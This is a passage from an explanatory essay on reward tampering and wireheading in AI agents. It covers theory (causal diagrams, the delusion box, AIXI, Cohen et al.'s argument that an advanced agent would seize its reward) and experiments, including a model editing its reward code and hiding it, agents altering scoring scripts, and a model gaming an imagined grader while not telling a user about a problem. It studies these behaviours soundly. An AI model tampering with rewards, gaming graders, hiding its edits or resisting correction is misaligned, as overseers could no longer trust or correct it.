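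The rule is more useful for ruling incentives out than for establishing them, because a path is necessary for an incentive but not sufficient. An arrow shows only that one thing can affect another. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so it is the same for a lever that adds 4 points of reward and one that adds a thousandth of a point.

A designer can remove an incentive to tamper by removing the path through which tampering increases the reward. The program that recommends posts, for example, could get more clicks by changing its user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The program then still gains by choosing posts the user likes, but not by changing what the user likes. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked had none of the posts influenced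 them.

### A reward function the agent can change

In the textbook picture, the reward function is a fixed rule outside the agent's reach. In practice it is usually a program on a computer, and a capable agent might find a way to edit it. The DeepMind model therefore treats the function's settings as part of the world, with a variable Θ_t for the settings in force at step t:

R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

Here S_t is the state of everything else, such as where the gems are. The agent's first action, A_1, can now affect the next reward by two routes:

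A_1 → S_2 → R_2

A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2

The designer wants the agent to use the first route. The second route also meets the path rule, so an ordinary reward maximizer may have an incentive to change the function. It has no such incentive if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because changing it could not increase the reward.

Users sometimes correct reward functions, so not every change to Θ is tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* defines tampering as influencing the reward function by breaking a condition that the user relies on to make the function match their intentions, at least eventually. For example, users assume that the agent doesn't edit the code or interfere with the feedback. Determining whether an agent has tampered therefore requires specifying which part of the world is the reward function and what its user assumed.

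### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there and no rocks. Two squares on the grid control the reward function:

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on that setting's square. The function mistakenly starts with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user stands on the agent's direct route and corrects both settings if the agent passes.

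Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, the goal area has room for all three, and the time spent moving them doesn't matter. The numbers below are points per step once everything is in place.

| What the agent does | Reward it receives | Score by the starting function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the diamond setting, then brings in everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoids the user and brings in the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
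| Passes the user and brings in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes future reward compares the numbers in the first column. It avoids the user, steps on the diamond square once, and collects 3 points per step. The designer values this behavior at −1, which is worse than doing nothing.

### Judging the future by the present function

Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007 while designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His solution was to have the agent predict future states and score them with the function it holds now. At step k, an ordinary agent maximizes

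R(S_(k+1); Θ_(k+1)) + R(S_(k+2); Θ_(k+2)) + ...

while an agent of Schmidhuber's kind maximizes

R(S_(k+1); Θ_k) + R(S_(k+2); Θ_k) + ...

Under current-reward-function optimization, Θ_k is already fixed when the agent acts, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the reward function. In the maze, it would pick up the gem worth 2 and leave the lever that sends a reward of 4, because its current reward function gives points for gems and the lever produces no gems.

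On the grid, the agent uses the second column of the table. It leaves the diamond setting alone because flipping it would lead the agent to bring in the diamond as well, which its current reward function penalizes. But whether it lets the user correct the reward function depends on how it predicts its own later behavior.

Suppose it foresees that a corrected function would make it collect diamonds later. By its present function that would be a bad outcome, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. The paper calls this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency to abandon an earlier plan because one's goal has changed. In the diagram, the incentive follows a longer path:

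A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3

The agent still scores R_3 with its first function, so Θ_2 matters to it only through its effect on the next action, A_2. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would generally want to preserve their goals for this reason. Turner's robot, which values tidiness and avoids its own reward button, is a similar case.

The alternative is a "TI-ignoring" agent, which plans as if its current reward function would determine all its future actions. No path now leads from Θ_2 to its score, so it has no incentive to change the function or to protect it. On the grid, it plans to fetch the rocks and takes the direct route, which passes the user. The user corrects the function, and the agent replans and collects the diamond.

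This good result depends on where the user stands. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to detour and would gather rocks. It is indifferent to correction and will not seek it out. It can also waste effort, for example by filling the goal area with rocks and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds.

A preserving agent protects a good reward function against accidents, but indifference seems safer if designers expect to make mistakes in their first reward function, because an indifferent agent lets the user repair it. Two textbook algorithms may already differ in this way. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, estimates the value of an action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, while SARSA bases its estimate on the action the agent actually takes next. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the agent's behavior,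 and that some versions of SARSA may take them into account.

The indifference also depends on assumptions about the reward function. The function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents can read it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not its own settings. The argument that a preserving agent will only want to preserve its function further requires that the function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change the function to learn from the user's reaction.

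### Functions learned from feedback

When developers train a reward function on human feedback, an agent could tamper with the feedback. In one hypothetical case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update to make its reward function always return the maximum reward.

An indifferent agent has no reason to do this, but it also cannot plan for corrections that it knows are coming. The paper's second remedy, known as uninfluenceable learning, allows such planning and makes the function that the agent expects to learn independent of the agent's actions.

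In one version, called direct learning, the agent tries to maximize the intended function itself. It treats that function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess −1. Guessing at once is worth 0 on average. If the agent first asks a user who answers correctly 90% of the time, its guess is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it forges the user's answer, it learns nothing, so its guess is still worth 0.

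On the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible. It wants corrections when they are informative, rather than trying to prevent them or being indifferent to them. If it wants information badly enough, it could interrogate the user by force. The agent also needs a model of how the user's feedback relates to the intended reward function. It never observes the intended rewards, so it cannot learn this model from experience, and the designer has to supply it. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

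In the second, counterfactual version, the agent predicts what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and pursues that function. On the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds whatever happens to the real settings. Manipulating the real user doesn't change what the user would have done under the safe policy. But the agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

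*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests combining the approaches. An agent could learn in an uninfluenceable way but be indifferent to changes in the learning process itself, so that the user could replace the process if it caused trouble. (Decoupled approval, a more practical relative of these ideas, asks for feedback on an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes.)

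### False inputs

Even an unchanged reward function can reward the wrong thing if it receives false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver show the car at its destination, and then stop driving. The extreme case is the delusion box, an imagined device that gives an agent complete control over what its reward function observes.

In another version of the grid, the agent and its reward function both rely on the same view of only four squares. The agent can add a fake diamond to this view by stepping on a special square. To get the most reward, it fills all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area. Current-reward-function optimization doesn't help here, because the current function also gives a high score to a view full of diamonds.

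One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that it can depend on whether the agent stepped on the special square. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable reward function always exists, because the designer could give reward only as long as the agent follows that policy. On this grid, the policy is to move one step up, move one step right and then stop. But a designer who can write out the whole policy hardly needs reinforcement learning.

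In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more promising remedy, in which the reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures of diamonds should know they are pictures, so it would not believe there were more diamonds and would gain no extra reward.

For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One world model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behavior. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its world model, as the preserving agent on the first grid protected its reward function. A TI-ignoring design removes that incentive too.

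The agent's need to see also limits input tampering. If the agent shares a camera with the reward function, every fake diamond hides something the agent may need to know about. Giving the reward function its own camera makes tampering more attractive, because the agent can then fake that camera's input without blocking its own view.

### Sycophancy to subterfuge

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a language model would edit its own reward function after training that rewarded milder kinds of cheating. Anthropic's 2024 account of the work and the paper by Carson Denison and colleagues are both titled *Sycophancy to subterfuge*.

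The researchers trained a model in a sequence of environments, each with an opportunity to cheat. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look complete. They then tested the model, without further training, in an environment that gave it access to what appeared to be its own reward code, to see what it would do after learning to cheat in the others. They also told the model that it was in training and gave it a scratchpad for reasoning that they said nobody would read.

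The model edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In 7 of those trials it also hid what it had done. (Turner's figure of 8 in 33,000 is close to the number of trials in which the model hid its edit, not the total number in which it made one.) A model trained only to be helpful made no attempts in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137.

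Anthropic then tried to train the behavior away. Adding harmlessness training made no significant difference. Training the model to stop being sycophantic reduced the editing substantially but did not end it.

Critics disputed what the edits meant. In the final environment, a user asked how many episodes of training the model had been through. The model found a file with a reward function that always returned −10 and another with a test to check that nobody had changed the function, but neither contained the answer. In one transcript, the model changed −10 to −9 because it thought the user wanted to see progress, and it told the user about the improvement. In another, it deleted the test, remarked that the file had been stopping it from hacking the reward, and set the reward to a million. A reader who reviewed seven of the transcripts rated two fully malicious, one partly malicious, three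 partly benign and one neither.

One of the researchers replied that the edits were objectionable even when the model seemed to mean well, because the user had only asked for a number. But the researcher agreed that the paper should have described the more innocent cases, and that it was fair to criticize the set-up as artificial and confusing.

The model had learned from its instructions that a preference model, a kind of reward model, produced its rewards. But the file did not use one, and it returned the same number whatever the model did. The diagram therefore has no arrow from that file to any reward used in training. The experiment could show that a model would edit something it took to be its reward function, but not that it would do so to get actual reward.

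The comparison with the helpful-only model is still good evidence that the earlier training changed something, because confusion alone should have affected both models. That training may have taught the model to want reward, or only made it more likely to alter files when a number looked bad. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the experiment as "weakly plausible" evidence for reward hacking. It cites the artificial sequence of environments and the low rate of tampering, and says the main uncertainty is whether models would tamper under natural conditions.

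### Later experiments

Tampering is much more common when training rewards it directly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer a question and then grade their own answer. In one condition, the grade the model gave itself was its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized news articles in that condition, its grades rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the quality of its summaries, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed at about 0.05. Quality reached about 0.20 when the reward was based on that overlap instead.

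In a third condition, the model still graded itself, but the grade didn't affect its reward. Its grades for summaries were too high by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still did the task, answering about 75% of the questions correctly.

This result is expected under policy gradient training, because every high grade the model wrote led to a high reward and so became more likely. A habit of writing high grades would explain it, even if the model had no desire for reward. The Anthropic experiment was weaker evidence that tampering is common, but it came closer to testing for a motive, because the model had never been rewarded for editing the reward file.

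In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) found that a shortcut can also impair an agent's learning. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for the task, it received a bonus for meeting artificial "needs", such as seeing something new or picking up an object. Some agents also had a free action that reset every need at once and gave the agent the bonus. Averaged over training, the success rate was 83% without the reset and 14% with it. Agents that received no bonus also did better than those with the reset.

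The reset changed the needs that the reward function read, so it counts as tampering with the function's inputs. It probably did so much damage because the bonus no longer guided the agent toward keys and doors. In an earlier study with a similar bonus, agents learned to press the reset and stopped solving the task, although solving it was still the optimal plan.

Other researchers have given language models access to the code or the observations behind their scores. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents built on two small open models to improve a machine learning program, and left the scoring script in the same workspace. The agents changed how the score was computed or reported in about half of the episodes, without being told to. None of these changes succeeded when the researchers scored the work with a clean copy of the script kept outside the workspace, but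 this protection made a typical episode take 25% to 31% longer.

Any change to the scoring counted as an attempt to tamper, so the figure may include clumsy edits as well as deliberate ones. The scores were also not used to train these agents, so the agents tampered with a measurement, not a reward signal.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on older grid puzzles, including one about watering tomatoes where one square makes every tomato look watered without watering any. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.26 and its true reward 3.41, so it probably spent some time on that square. But its observed reward was far below the maximum of about 55, and the instructions did not explain what earned reward. The model may have ended up on the square without intending to inflate its observed reward.

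The effects of tampering can last longer when an agent improves its own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) considers agents that rewrite their harness, the code that runs a model's tools and checks its work. Later versions inherit these changes, so disabling a check once can affect all of them. In the diagram, one action would change Θ for all later steps.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

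The diagrams describe what an optimal agent would do if it had a given objective. They do not show whether training produces an agent with that objective, which is the question of inner alignment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* states that it deals only with outer alignment, the question of whether the objective used in training is a good one.

The distinction is easy to miss when a diagram labels something as the agent's utility. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call this utility "a kind of fiction" once a policy stops learning, because the policy then runs without receiving any reward. They argue that the fiction is still useful because the agent acts as if it were maximizing the reward it had in training.

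An incentive in a diagram of a task is neither necessary nor sufficient for the corresponding behavior in a trained agent. In a diagram of CoinRun, the path to the reward runs through the coin and not the end wall, but the trained agent ran to the wall. Metoyer's earlier agents kept pressing the reset even though the best plan included solving the task.

The remedies have the same limitation. In a program that plans by comparing predicted futures, a programmer can specify that the current reward function scores all of them. A language model trained by policy gradient has no line of code that specifies this. Developers can change its rewards, but whether it then judges the future by its current standards, and whether it resists changes to those standards, depends on what it learned.

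## Utility over observations and utility over the world

The delusion box and Hibbard's remedy of scoring an agent's beliefs, both ideas in the theory of reward tampering, came out of earlier work on AIXI. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical description of a perfectly general learner. It is a theoretical planner, and even Turner agrees that its goal is reward. Because AIXI always picks the best plan according to its own beliefs, researchers can work out what an agent with a given objective would do without asking whether training would produce that objective.

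### AIXI reads its own reward

At each step AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines as an observation together with a reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau treat the reward as part of the observation and write the agent's choice in three lines:

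next action = the a with the highest V(ha)

V(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) × V(hao)

V(h) = w(h) × u(h) + max_a V(ha)

The symbols mean the following:

- h is the history, the full list of actions and observations up to some step. Adding an action gives ha, and adding the observation that follows gives hao.
- ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent gives to observing o next.
- u(h) is the utility of the latest step. For AIXI it is simply the reward in the latest observation.
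- w(h) is the weight on that step. In the simplest version it is 1 for a fixed number of future steps and 0 after that.

The second line averages over what the agent might observe, and the third adds the utility of a step to the value of the best action after it. The agent applies these two lines in turn to look ahead to the end of its horizon.

AIXI gets its probabilities by considering every program that could be producing its observations. It discards programs that conflict with its history and gives each remaining program of |q| bits a weight of 2^(−|q|), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, these hypotheses cover the reward function as well as the rest of the environment, so AIXI has to learn what it gets rewarded for. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same starting beliefs, though others can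 earn more in particular environments.

In the networks described earlier, the reward signal went to a training algorithm, and any score on the screen went to the policy. AIXI has no separate training algorithm. The number it maximizes is the number it reads, so reward and observed score are one thing, and anyone who changes the reading has changed the reward. *Universal agents and utility functions* pictures AIXI as an agent that wants the bars on a screen to be as high as possible and cannot connect them to anything in the environment. (A second counter elsewhere in the picture would be different. AIXI would use it as evidence about future rewards, but would not want it to be high.)

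### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's delusion box sits between the environment and the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program d for the box to run. The environment produces an observation o_e, and the agent receives

o = d(o_e)

At first the program leaves everything unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box is there, and then ask which of four agents would use it:

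- The reinforcement learner sets the reward in its observations to 1, the maximum.
- The goal-seeker gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and prefers this to happen early. It uses the box to display success.
- The prediction-seeker gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It makes the box output something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeker wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It does not keep using the box, because a display it programmed itself teaches it nothing about the environment behind it.

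The reinforcement learner doesn't even need to be sure. Let p be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it could earn honestly if so. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), if we generously assume full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

p > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is about 67% when the honest reward is 0.5 and about 91% when it is 0.9. An agent that already does well therefore needs stronger evidence to reach the threshold, but it will find that evidence if it explores enough.

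The goal-seeker needs far less confidence because its utility halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes 10 steps and using the box to display success takes 3, the box is worth using once the probability that it works exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128.

Ring and Orseau call these results statements with arguments, not theorems, and their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers only a version that already knows its environment. They also point out that the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations when they use the box, so they can no longer see the real environment. The reinforcement learner can overwrite the reward alone and still observe everything else accurately, so it remains as capable as before.

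AIXI's mathematics puts the agent outside its environment, where nothing can damage it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) instead describes a real agent as one physical system among others, with parts that can change. Ring and Orseau partly capture this by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only possible change replaces the agent with a program that always sets the box to 0. The reinforcement learner can get a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code survives, so the best policy for reward is also the best policy for survival. A goal-seeker has a harder choice because it might need to watch for threats, which it cannot do while using the box to display success. It could first find a safe state, for example by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. An agent that no longer cares about its task would therefore still have a reason to act on the world.

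### A utility function inside the agent

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced the reward with a function that the agent itself applies to possible futures. This observation-utility agent chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ_h P(h | past, a) × U(h)

Here h ranges over the complete histories that might follow, P gives their probabilities, and U is the utility the designer has assigned to each history. AIXI has the same form if U adds up the rewards recorded in h. The designs differ when U depends on something else, such as the number of gems that the camera records going into the agent's bag. With this U, as with current-reward-function optimization, the agent gains nothing from using the lever on the reward channel or from rewriting U.

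Often the designer cannot write U down. Dewey's extension gives the agent a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on what the agent observes:

Σ_h P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

This gives the agent a way to cheat again. Suppose a maze has 10 red gems and 2 blue ones, the user wants only one colour, and the agent has time to collect gems of only one colour. The agent thinks the user is equally likely to want red or blue, and each gem of the right colour is worth 1. If it asks and gets an honest answer, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it tricks the user into answering "red", and every answer counts as true under P(U | h), its expected utility is 10. Under a better P(U | h), the tricked answer would leave red and blue equally likely. Collecting red gems would then be worth only 5, so the agent would do better by asking honestly.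 But the designer has to define P(U | h) so that this holds for every trick, including those nobody has thought of.

### Three uses of an evaluator

Abram Demski sorts these designs by how the agent uses its evaluator, the program or person that judges outcomes. The running example in Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* is a system that learns to build bridges using a network trained to recognize successful bridge-building.

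| How the agent uses the evaluator | Gains from tampering with it? | Gains from a video of a bridge? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts its future output and tries to raise it | Yes | Yes | Anything that produces a high output |
| Applies the present evaluator to the observations it expects | No | Yes | Faked observations |
| Applies the present evaluator to the states of the world it expects | No | No, if its model is accurate | The evaluator picks out the wrong thing in the model |

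The delusion box defeats the agent in the second row if its evaluator looks only at observations, as in Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker. A designer can train the evaluator to reject a trick, such as placing a television in front of the camera, by labelling examples of it as failures. But the designer would have to foresee every trick, and the rest of the system may keep learning while the evaluator stays the same.

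To get the agent in the third row, the designer trains a world model purely for prediction, then trains the evaluator on states of that model instead of on camera images. The agent would then reject a new trick because the plan wouldn't produce a bridge. If the model later changes, the designer can retrain the evaluator on the same examples.

Demski finds a serious flaw in this design too. Because people labelled the training examples, the system could learn that "bridge-building" means the situations people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for it. That interpretation fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and better if someone mislabelled an example. Extra negative examples cannot rule it out, because labelling a situation "not a bridge" also removes it from the set of situations labelled as bridges. Demski tentatively suggests asking people about imaginary worlds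 where someone builds a bridge and nobody is there to label it, but this would require the system to explain its model in terms people understand.

Judging predicted futures by a fixed measure of a person's satisfaction doesn't prevent wireheading, because the agent might still manipulate the person into being easy to satisfy. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, and tampering with the evaluator's output the easy one. An approval-directed agent takes whichever single action a person would most approve of, so it doesn't plan to gain future approval. But it depends on an accurate model of that person's judgment and may do worse than agents that plan ahead.

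### Utility over a model the agent has yet to learn

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, works out the third design mathematically. Hibbard takes the idea from human motivation and gives the example of some pet dogs that are out of sight. They are probably in the kitchen and, since they make no noise, probably resting. Hibbard cares about their happiness and judges it from this mental model, not from what is in view. A film would give Hibbard false observations, but these would update only a mental model of make-believe.

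The agent computes utility in two steps. It first finds the program q that best explains its history, weighing how well each program fits against how simple it is:

q = the program with the highest P(h | q) × ρ(q)

It then averages utility over the hidden states z that the program might have passed through:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent has to predict the state of a switch that can change at random on every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and it can overwrite its own observations of the switch. If it leaves them intact, it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites them, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. The agent has a practical reason to keep observing the switch, because its score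 depends on the switch's actual state rather than on its observations.

Hibbard offers examples rather than a general proof, and notes a limit to this reasoning. If the world is fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it, so false observations would neither help nor harm the agent. An inaccurate model brings simpler dangers, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

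The harder problem is that the designer has to specify the utility function before the agent has learned the model to which it applies. This is not a problem in a fully known environment. Everitt and Hutter (2016) give the example of chess, where a designer can assign utility directly to winning positions, though they consider having to specify the function by hand a drawback. Hibbard thinks the task is impossible if nothing is known about the environment. For the physical world, which is partly known, Hibbard proposes using descriptions such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which the agent matches to its model once it has one.

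A description like this may match nothing in the learned model, or more than one thing. John Smith, for example, might appear as a person, a medical record or a voice on the telephone. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist, without giving their details, and says that an agent that finds no match may fail or keep exploring until it finds one. Hibbard defends the approach by arguing that a utility function over observations has the same problem, because nobody can choose good observations to aim for without knowing something about the environment.

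That defence is fair, but it does not make it any easier to match people's values to variables in an agent's model. *The Pointers Problem* attributes the difficulty to the fact that people's values concern hidden variables in their own models of the world. An agent that predicts a room perfectly from the positions of its atoms may have no variable for "gem", let alone one for "healthy". The essay describes this as the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI.

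### The box and the camera

In Hibbard's design, the designer tries to specify which part of the world matters. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, instead consider an agent that has to learn this from its rewards. They imagine a box that measures how good the state of the world is and displays the result as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the reading as its reward.

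While everything works, the agent cannot tell whether its reward is the state of the world, the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Suppose the world rates 0.8. The three hypotheses predict these rewards:

| Situation | Reward is the state of the world | Reward is the number on the box | Reward is the camera's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works normally | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
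| Someone makes the box display 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| A sheet of paper marked 1 covers the display | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

A proximal model ties reward to the camera's reading, while a distal model ties it to something further from the agent, such as the number on the box. Only the proximal model is right in all three situations, because the agent receives whatever the camera reads. The designers cannot refute this model by sending a corrective reward, since that reward would also have to come through the camera. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent cannot separate the message from its referent, the thing the message is about.

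From this they conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its own reward. The argument rests on six assumptions.

One assumption is that the agent can think of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can. A person shown the box and the camera immediately thinks of both models, so an advanced planner presumably would too. The argument is weaker on whether these hypotheses matter to the agent. If Turner is right that a trained policy need not maximize predicted reward, it could understand the camera perfectly without valuing the reading.

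The agent must also weigh what it could gain by learning against what it would lose, and act on the result. Suppose it cares about the next 1,000 steps, and running the paper test means losing one step's reward, 0.8. If the proximal model is right, keeping the paper there brings an extra 0.2 per step, or about 200 in total. The test is worth running if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above 0.8/200, or 1 in 250.

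One objection is that an agent like AIXI might never cover the display. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI does not explore enough, and it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of the actions it doesn't take. This is only limited reassurance, because designers want to fix poor exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a method such as Thompson sampling alleviates the problem, and an agent that explores better is more likely to cover the display.

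Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent has no strong initial bias against the proximal model. With AIXI's weighting, the bias depends on how many more bits the proximal model takes to write. If these are the only two models, the agent in the example runs the test when the difference is 7 bits, which gives the proximal model a starting probability of 1 in 129, but not when it is 8 bits, which gives 1 in 257. If the agent cares about a million steps, it runs the test even at a difference of 17 bits. The real difference may well be small, because the agent has to model the camera anyway to predict what it will see.

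This is probably the most contestable of the six assumptions, because designers can choose the bias. The direct learner in the work on reward tampering has a model that treats feedback only as evidence about the intended goal, so it gains nothing by forging feedback. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* also shows that AIXI keeps the bias of its starting beliefs indefinitely, which could help if the bias were the right one. But the designer would still have to specify the distal target in terms of a model that the agent has yet to learn, which is Hibbard's matching problem again. If the designer specifies the target wrongly, evidence from rewards cannot correct the error.

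The expected loss from the experiment must also be small whichever model is true. Holding up a sheet of paper for a moment is easy, but the agent may lose a lot if it is caught. If there is a 1% chance that people notice and switch the agent off, the expected loss rises from 0.8 to 8.8, and the test is worthwhile only if the agent gives the proximal model a probability of at least 4.4%. Good monitoring could therefore deter an agent that is unsure which model is true. Monitoring would be less of a deterrent if the agent found a test that nobody could see, or if dirt on the lens happened to make the two numbers differ, so that the agent learned the answer without running a test.

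Cohen and colleagues also assume that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this assumption fails for a system with only restricted actions, though internet access could open up many complex ones. The inference is also weak in itself, because an agent may be unable to seize its camera even if nobody has proved it, and a person who cannot rule out a plan may know too little about the obstacles.

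The final assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in a game it is possible to win. Towards AI's article compares people trying to stop such an agent to people playing Go against AlphaGo. But Go players start in roughly equal positions, whereas people would start with control of the electricity, the building and the camera, and could use other AI systems to help them. The argument therefore depends heavily on the condition that the agent can win, which in turn depends on the previous assumption about what a rich set of actions can achieve.

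If all six hold, the agent tries to keep the camera reading 1 for as long as possible. It might always be able to make this a little more certain by spending more resources on protecting the camera, much as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner turns into a survival agent. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends on every step of the argument, but the ambiguity between box and camera arises for any agent that learns its goal from a signal.

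Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways to avoid this problem and their concerns about each. One is myopia, or caring only about the near future. In the example above, an agent that looked only four steps ahead could gain at most 0.8 from the paper, so the test would never be worthwhile. The others are imitating people, avoiding risk, inferring a goal from people's behaviour, and quantilization, in which the agent picks at random among fairly good actions instead of searching for the best one.

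### AIXI without a reward

Partly because of the conclusion about AIXI's drive for reward, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define a version of AIXI with almost any utility function. Others had suggested particular alternatives, such as the version in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, which assigns one utility to the entire sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter develop general mathematics for such agents and prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision.

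Without that condition there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets no utility.

Their utility functions still take histories as input, so a poorly chosen one would leave the agent as vulnerable to the delusion box as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker. But histories include actions, so a designer who knew which actions program the box could give low utility to any history that contains them.

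Giving up the reward also means deciding how to treat histories that stop. Some of the programs AIXI considers produce observations for a while and then nothing. One can interpret the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next, and the choice can change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where action 1 always brings a reward of 1, while action 2 brings 2 but has an even chance of ending the history each time. The reward at step t has a weight of 1/2^t. If ending means death, with no further reward, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better.

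Wyeth and Hutter's alternative treats the ending as ignorance and assumes the worst continuation the agent considers possible. In this environment every reward is at least 1, so the worst case is a reward of 1 at each remaining step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. They do not think pessimism is necessarily the right response to ignorance, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

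## Language models and the judgment of the grader

Unlike AIXI, which observes its reward at every step but has to infer what earns it, a language model usually sees no reward number while it works. It has, however, been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

A language model has to rely on its beliefs about its grader, the person, program or model that scores its output. Its training text includes both code with tests and discussions of how companies train AI systems, so it can often predict what the grader will check.

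Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes an early version of the model reasoning about how it would be graded. In one task, the model had to add a post to a business's social-media scheduling tool. Nothing in the task mentioned grading, but the model wondered whether a grader would look for a signature in the stored post, and listed what the grader "probably checks". In another task, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date, and didn't tell the user about the problem. Anthropic found such cases early in training and saw no clear ones in the final model, but was concerned because they implied that the model cared more about appearing to succeed than about doing the task.

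### Reward-seeking, high reward and metagaming

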